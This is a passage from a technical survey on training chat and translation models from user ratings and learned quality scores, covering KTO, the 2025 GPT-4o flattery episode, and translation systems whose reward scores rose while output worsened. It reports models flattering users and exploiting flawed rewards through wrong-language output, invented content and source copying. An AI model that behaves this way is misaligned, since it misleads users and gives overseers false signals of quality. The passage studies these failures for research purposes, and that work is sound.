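Companies can't easily collect comparisons from chatbot users, who normally see one answer to a question and can say only whether it was good. As in other bandit problems, there is no feedback on the answers not shown. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method for training on these ratings of single answers. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome against a reference point and that each further gain or loss matters less to them.

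KTO starts from how much training has changed an answer's probability:

r_θ(x, y) = log( p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

The loss for a good answer is 1 − σ(β(r_θ − z₀)), and the loss for a bad one is 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r_θ)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

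If a user gives "heavy storm over the capital" a thumbs-down, with z₀ = 0 and, for illustration, β = 1, then r_θ starts at 0 and the loss at 0.5. Halving the translation's probability lowers the loss to 0.33, cutting it to a tenth of its starting value lowers the loss to 0.09, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers the loss to 0.01. Further cuts barely reduce the loss, so training largely stops lowering the probability.

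KTO also avoids a flaw in the 2017 objective, which favoured keeping every logged translation, good or bad. A bad rating lowers that translation's probability, and the reference point z₀ rises if the model makes everything in the log more likely. But the model still cannot learn from a thumbs-down on "heavy storm" what to use instead.

To test KTO against DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two examples, labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. In a stricter test, they kept only one answer per prompt. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four sets of test questions.

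| Test questions | Starting model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Difficult reasoning | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO did much better than DPO in mathematics and reasoning and about the same elsewhere, even with half the data. In another experiment, with 72 per cent less data than the full set, the KTO model beat the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for DPO, a gap within the margin of error. KTO also worked when the researchers threw away 90 per cent of the good answers, provided they gave the remaining ones more weight.

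The ratings in these tests were cleaner than real user ratings, because an answer was labelled bad if it had lost a comparison with a second answer, which a user would not have seen. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of turning comparisons into ratings naive. They argue that KTO would tolerate errors because it largely ignores examples whose ratings differ strongly from the model's own estimates. It would also ignore correct ratings that differ strongly from those estimates. Later work has moved further from user ratings. *Step-KTO* (2025) trains models on mathematics problems with good or bad labels, and labels the final answer by automatically comparing it with the correct solution.

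### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users rarely give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 programmers who used a chat assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, collecting as many judgments as the 2020 summary project would take nearly 12 million turns. The researchers instead used the programmers' next messages, such as thanks for a fix that worked, which provide feedback in far more conversations.

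On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May it reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A trial with a small number of users before the release had looked positive, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

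OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown. They could well have played a part, because collecting more ratings does not correct a bias that users share, such as a liking for flattery.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar discovery by a team that runs a chat service. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups and whether a user would continue the conversation agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model, which had learned from comparisons. They were still unsuitable as rewards, for four reasons:

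- Users often skipped rating a useful question that clarified their request and rated the final answer, so the model came to prefer long answers to questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides exchange pleasantries, which rewarded flattery.
- The share of positive ratings varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the use, without assessing the answer.
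- The reward model paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

The eBay researchers had suspected the third problem in 2018, when they wondered whether customers were rating the product rather than the translation of its title. The chat team had a trustworthy reward model for comparison and used it to limit the damage. The team stopped optimising the user signals directly and kept them only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers. Again, a signal's average agreement did not reliably predict the result of training a system on it.

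### Learning from what users do and write

The eBay experiment had slight success with customers' search queries but failed with their star ratings. Recent studies also look for signals in users' behaviour and words. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), the closest to the eBay setting, trains a shopping assistant on customers' behaviour and on their remarks during the conversation, such as criticism of a suggestion or a comparison with another product. Training on behaviour improved the recommendations, and training on remarks improved how the assistant dealt with complaints. Using both worked best, and it was better to train on behaviour first. Prompting the assistant to correct itself during the conversation, without training, helped less.

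Unlike a thumbs-down, a user's remark identifies what is wrong, as the customer's word *candado* did at eBay. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) examines how much such remarks add. A language model revises its answers using either the user's feedback or only the rest of the conversation, and an automatic judge checks whether the revision resolves the user's complaint. The paper concludes that users notice things the model would miss by itself. Because a language model extracts the feedback and judges the result, the study measures usefulness by a standard that users did not set.

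*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models with reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations, using people's replies and their longer history with the assistant. The trained models were judged to suit individual users better than strong baselines did. The method learns from differences between people, which the Heidelberg study removed by standardisation. As in the eBay log, all the conversations came from a fixed collection. The researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, the loop that Sokolov and colleagues simulated in 2015.

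## 2023 to 2026: translation systems trained on learned quality scores

Since 2023, translation researchers have mostly turned to training systems on scores from quality models, neural networks that predict how a human evaluator would judge a translation. Developers of chat assistants still look for signals in what users do and write. Quality models learn from people's judgments of many earlier systems, so nobody has to rate the new system's output while it learns. Training on their scores improved translations in most experiments. In some, the scores rose while the translations got worse, and much of the later work tries to prevent this.

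### Quality models and the judgments behind them

In 2018, the Heidelberg group had ratings of only 800 translations, too few to train a reward model on ratings alone. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) blame such shortages for the limited success of earlier work with real ratings. Meanwhile, WMT had people evaluate the competing systems every year, and most public quality models were trained on those judgments.

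Evaluators first gave each translation an overall score, called a direct assessment, but later campaigns asked them to mark errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two usual sets of guidelines. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty passage and label its category and severity. A formula then calculates the score from these labels. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark faulty passages without categories, then score the translation from 0 to 100.

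Suppose a minor error costs one point and a major error five. An annotator might judge the headlines from the earlier sections like this:

| Translation | Sentence BLEU | Errors marked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm over the harbour | 0.67 | "harbour" (major) | −5 |
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | "storm" (minor) | −1 |
| violent storm above the capital | 0.04 | "storm", "above" (minor) | −2 |

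The headline that gives the wrong location for the storm falls from first to last. A quality model that predicts such scores can therefore be a better reward than BLEU.

Some quality models, such as COMET, compare the translation with a reference. Quality estimation models, such as COMET-QE, use only the source sentence and the translation, so they can score translations of text that has no reference. MetricX can score translations with or without a reference.

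Training a quality model on pooled human judgments eases two earlier difficulties. The judgments can be of other systems' translations, so a model trained on thousands of old judgments can score any number of new translations. Fitting one model to many annotators also averages out much of their individual inconsistency, as averaging sixteen students' ratings did at Heidelberg. The model can still be biased, making the same kind of error every time.

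The dispute over scores and comparisons also applies to how quality models are trained. *RIVAL* (2025) describes one such model, ReMedy, which learns from pairwise preferences to avoid the noise in absolute ratings.

### A reward that rose while translations got worse

Zhiwei He and colleagues tested quality estimation models as rewards on two systems: Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and NLLB, a translation network with 1.3 billion. They first trained both on reference translations, then continued with RAFT. In each round, the system translated 1,024 sentences eight times each, the quality model scored all 8,192 translations, and the system trained on the highest-scoring one for each sentence. Ten rounds for Llama 2 required about 82,000 scores and no new human judgments.

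The table shows the results with COMET-QE, averaged over four translation directions. BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference.

| System and languages | BLEURT before | After RAFT | After RAFT with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: English with Chinese and German | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| NLLB: English with Chinese and German | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2: Ukrainian with English and Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
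| NLLB: Ukrainian with English and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

In three of the four settings, BLEURT fell at some stage of training while the reward kept rising. In the last setting, BLEURT fell from the start and ended 18 points lower.

RAFT can amplify errors in COMET-QE's scores, as a Chinese title about drinking whisky shows. COMET-QE gave the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", and 4.58 to a German translation, although the task was to translate into English. RAFT would choose the version with the invented rules and train on it. The system then produces more translations of this kind, which RAFT also chooses, so a rare mistake can spread quickly late in training.

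Scores from eBay's 2018 reward model had also risen without better BLEU, and that model had learned from unreliable star ratings. COMET-QE had learned from much better judgments and still overrated broken output, so better raters alone don't solve the problem. Those judgments were of translations submitted by competing systems, which probably include few in the wrong language.

Testing with a second metric did not always reveal the damage. For Czech to Ukrainian, the collapsed system's COMET score rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while its BLEURT score fell from 43.4 to 30.1. He et al. suspect that COMET and COMET-QE both score output in the wrong language too highly. They also warn that quality models and test metrics are mostly trained on the same WMT data. This is a less obvious form of the 2015 problem of using BLEU as both the reward and the test metric.

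Their remedy changes the reward:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P, if the translation is in the wrong language or far too long or short for its source

and leaves r(x, y) unchanged otherwise. They set P to infinity, so RAFT never selects such a translation. In the whisky example, only the correct version remains. The penalty turned the loss of 18 points into a gain of 6.6, but it cannot catch a fluent invention of normal length, and programs that identify languages are unreliable for very rare ones.

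Gains can also be uneven across translation directions. With a version of COMET-QE trained further on MQM judgments, NLLB gained an average of 8.2 BLEURT points on the Chinese and German task. Translation into English improved by 19.3 points from German and 14.5 from Chinese, while translation out of English got slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that the system improved where the reward was easiest to raise.

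Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with the penalty, and judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5 per cent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they do not measure how often training improved the translations. The translators did not judge the Ukrainian and Czech systems, where the reward had been most misleading.

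The experiments confirmed one condition reported in 2017, that the starting system must already be good. Larger networks improved more when trained on the scores, and a network without broad pretraining did not improve, even after learning from 80 million reference translations.

### Choosing translations with the same scores

A quality model can also improve translations without changing the system. The system produces several candidates for a sentence, and the quality model picks the one it scores highest. At about the same time as He and colleagues, Ramos and colleagues compared different uses of a quality model in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023). Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, summarise that work as testing a quality model for filtering the training data, supplying the reward, and reranking candidates. They report notable improvements in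 translation quality.

Reranking takes extra computing time for every sentence translated, while training takes it only once. Both methods make progress harder to measure. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that choosing translations with one metric distorts the scores of related metrics and reduces their agreement with people. In their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the WMT organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank candidates, and said that an official ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

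How a system chooses among candidate translations also matters. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that the University of Amsterdam team's contrastive reranking agreed with human judgments much better than the standard methods did.

### Preference pairs that can reject the reference

Ordinary training treats every reference translation as correct. Xu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). As described in *InPars+* (2025), a paper on search engines that borrows the method, each source sentence comes with three translations: the reference, one by a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one by the system in training. A metric that needs no reference picks the preferred and rejected translations.

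An Amazon product description from 2017 shows the advantage. The reference translation for *für starke, glänzende nägel* was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". Suppose the stronger model writes "for strong, shiny nails" and the system being trained writes "for strong, bright nails". A good metric would rank the reference last, so training would make its faulty English less likely, whereas ordinary training would make it more likely.

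The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares each translation's probability with its probability under the starting model. Contrastive preference optimisation replaces the starting model with a uniform distribution, which gives every output the same probability and so cancels out. The preference part of the loss then becomes

−log [ p_θ(y⁺ | x)^β / (p_θ(y⁺ | x)^β + p_θ(y⁻ | x)^β) ]

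where y⁺ is the preferred translation, y⁻ the rejected one, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that Heidelberg used in 2018, except that the system's own log-probability takes the place of the reward model's score.

This approach gives a system less opportunity to exploit the quality model than repeated sampling does, because the quality model ranks only three finished translations. However, any systematic preference in the quality model still determines which translations the system imitates.

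### Group-relative rewards and gaps in the quality models

By 2026 many researchers trained language models to translate with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each sentence, the model samples a group of translations and a program scores them. The update uses each score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction resembles REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), but the division has a side effect:

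| Scores of three translations | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 | 0.15, 0, −0.15 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| −1, −5, −20 | 11.5, 5.5, −17 | 0.94, 0.45, −1.39 |

GRPO updates the translation model about as strongly for a difference of a tenth of a point as for the difference between a good and a useless translation. If three translations are nearly equal, errors in the quality model's scores can determine which one becomes more likely.

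Liu and colleagues used GRPO to improve translation for languages with few reference translations. Their reward was MetricX, which gives scores from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. They found that it barely penalised several serious faults. These are its scores for four outputs when the task was to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese:

| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
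| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation, printed twice | −2.91 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |

A related model, xCOMET, scored the Korean version 97.90 out of 100. In some translation directions, training language models on such scores led them to repeat the source sentence.

The researchers therefore combined three checks:

r(x, y) = −25 if the output is in the wrong language, and otherwise MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1

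F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. It combines the share of translated words that match a source word with the share of source words that match a translated one. If the five-word German headline is translated as "heavy storm over the capital with hail expected until evening", all five source words match but only five of the ten English words do, so F1 is 0.67. The invented hail forecast lowers the bonus from 20 to 13.3, a drop far larger than the differences in the table. A program also removes passages in the wrong language before the comparison, because words copied from the source would match perfectly.

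Training on this reward needed only untranslated text. It raised the average score of LLaMAX, a language model with 8 billion parameters, from 17.3 to 19.5 across 1,414 translation directions in spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages. The score given by Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100. NLLB, an older system with about a sixth of the parameters, scored higher than the trained LLaMAX in spBLEU, at 24.3, and about the same in xCOMET.

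Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the algorithm. They sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained LLaMAX on the selected translations as references. This achieved about 70 per cent of the gain in spBLEU but only 36 per cent of the gain in xCOMET.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that write out their reasoning before translating. When training rewarded only COMET scores, BLEU fell rapidly, as the models produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward made both scores rise, but BLEU requires a reference translation for every training sentence.

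### Rewards for marked errors

*PAMT* (2026) explains that standard GRPO applies the reward for a finished translation equally to every word in it. Researchers at eBay and Heidelberg had tried to fix this weakness with marked phrases and errors.

A quality model can supply the marks automatically. xCOMET predicts which passages contain errors and how serious they are. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) converts those severities into a reward for each word. If xCOMET marked "storm" as an error in "heavy storm over the capital", that word would receive a lower reward than the other four. Liu and colleagues report that this helped more than sentence-level feedback. Heidelberg's marks had hardly beaten one weight per sentence, but xCOMET can mark as many sentences as the training needs. Its marks depend on the model's accuracy, however,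 and it can hardly have marked many errors in a Korean translation that it scored at 97.90.

*PAMT* instead rewards steps in a model's reasoning. A step earns a positive reward if it makes the reference translation more predictable to a separate model. This distinguishes useful steps from useless ones, but again works only for sentences with references.

### Language models as judges

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere trained a commercial translation model for 50 languages. To decide which automatic score to trust, the team first compared several with human annotations of 24,000 translated segments. For each pair of translations, a score counted as correct if it picked the same winner as the annotators, or a tie when they did. A language model given instructions for judging translations was correct 51.0 per cent of the time, against 44.9 for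 xCOMET and 43.7 for spBLEU. That is better than guessing among three outcomes, but the language model still disagreed with the annotators on almost half of the pairs.

Cohere used language models as judges throughout training. The table shows the score after each stage on WMT's 2025 test sentences, averaged over 14 languages.

| Stage | Score from a language model judge |
|---|---|
| General training on examples | 71.3 |
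| Training on selected translations | 76.2 |
| DPO | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge as reward | 80.0 |
| Short second round of DPO | 81.8 |

Reinforcement learning was the only stage that brought no overall gain. It made translations more faithful to the source but lowered quality for some languages with little training data, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. The second round of DPO reversed this decline.

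The first round of DPO used an automatic form of post-editing. The system translated a text, a judge marked the errors, and a third model corrected them, up to ten times. The original and the corrected version formed a preference pair. Berger and colleagues had built such pairs from human corrections in 2024. Cohere's version corrects the current model's mistakes, so it avoids the outdated corrections that Amazon struggled with.

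Human judgments became less useful for training. Kocmi and colleagues tried to train a model to find translation errors from human annotations alone, but it barely improved on the starting model. They suspected that the annotators were inconsistent and used a judge's annotations instead. The translation system also learned little from random texts, because it already translated more than 90 per cent of the training documents without major errors, so they selected difficult ones. Anyone collecting ratings for a system this good would need to do the same.

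On WMT's 2026 test, a GPT-5.6 Sol judge gave Cohere's translator 83.6 and Google Translate 68.2, but on an older test xCOMET scored them almost equally, at 80.6 and 80.8. Kocmi and colleagues argue that systems now make so few errors on the older test that xCOMET's bias toward certain words affects scores more than the errors do. This is plausible, but Cohere had also used a judge with similar instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol's to select its training data, which could have raised its score on the newer test. Only a human comparison of the two systems could separate these explanations.

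Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for every translation task. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary examples used the required terms in 94.0 per cent of cases, against 91.3 for the team's earlier system trained with GRPO. The newer model's translations were also more similar to the references overall. The two systems also had different training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of GRPO.

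### What human evaluators can distinguish

Human evaluation remains the final test, but good systems have become hard to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examined eight systems that WMT's annotators had scored under ESA. Those scores separated the systems into two groups, with seven systems in the same one. New annotations under ESA separated them into six groups, and the paper's own more detailed guidelines produced seven. Most of the improvement therefore came without a change of protocol, which suggests that the annotators and their working conditions mattered more than the protocol. The Heidelberg and OpenAI studies had suggested the same. The rankings also depended on which quality annotators judged, so no single score settled which system was best.

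WMT has since looked for ways to combine scores with comparisons. The 2026 conference programme, as copied in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists a paper on an ESA method in which evaluators see several translations at once.

Automatic annotators may soon do more of this work. *Beyond Prompts* reports that its language model evaluators found errors as well as experts did, at about a twentieth of the cost. Cheaper annotation would make judgments plentiful, but they could still be biased.

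### The place of users

None of the five training stages that Kocmi and colleagues describe uses customer ratings. People contributed in other ways, by writing some of the translations for the first stage, supplying the annotations for choosing a judge, and noticing in early tests that the system handled formality and idioms badly. Commercial services with unpublished methods may make more use of their users' reactions. For example, Kocmi and colleagues could access DeepL's translator only through its public interface and could not confirm how it works.

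Cohere's customers can state a preference directly by giving the system a glossary of required terms. To teach the system to follow glossaries, the developers had a language model replace names in a reference translation with equally valid alternatives and list the alternatives in a glossary. They then trained the system to prefer the rewritten translation to the original. A shop could use such a glossary to require *candado* for a bicycle lock, the word that eBay's system had to infer from a customer's search.
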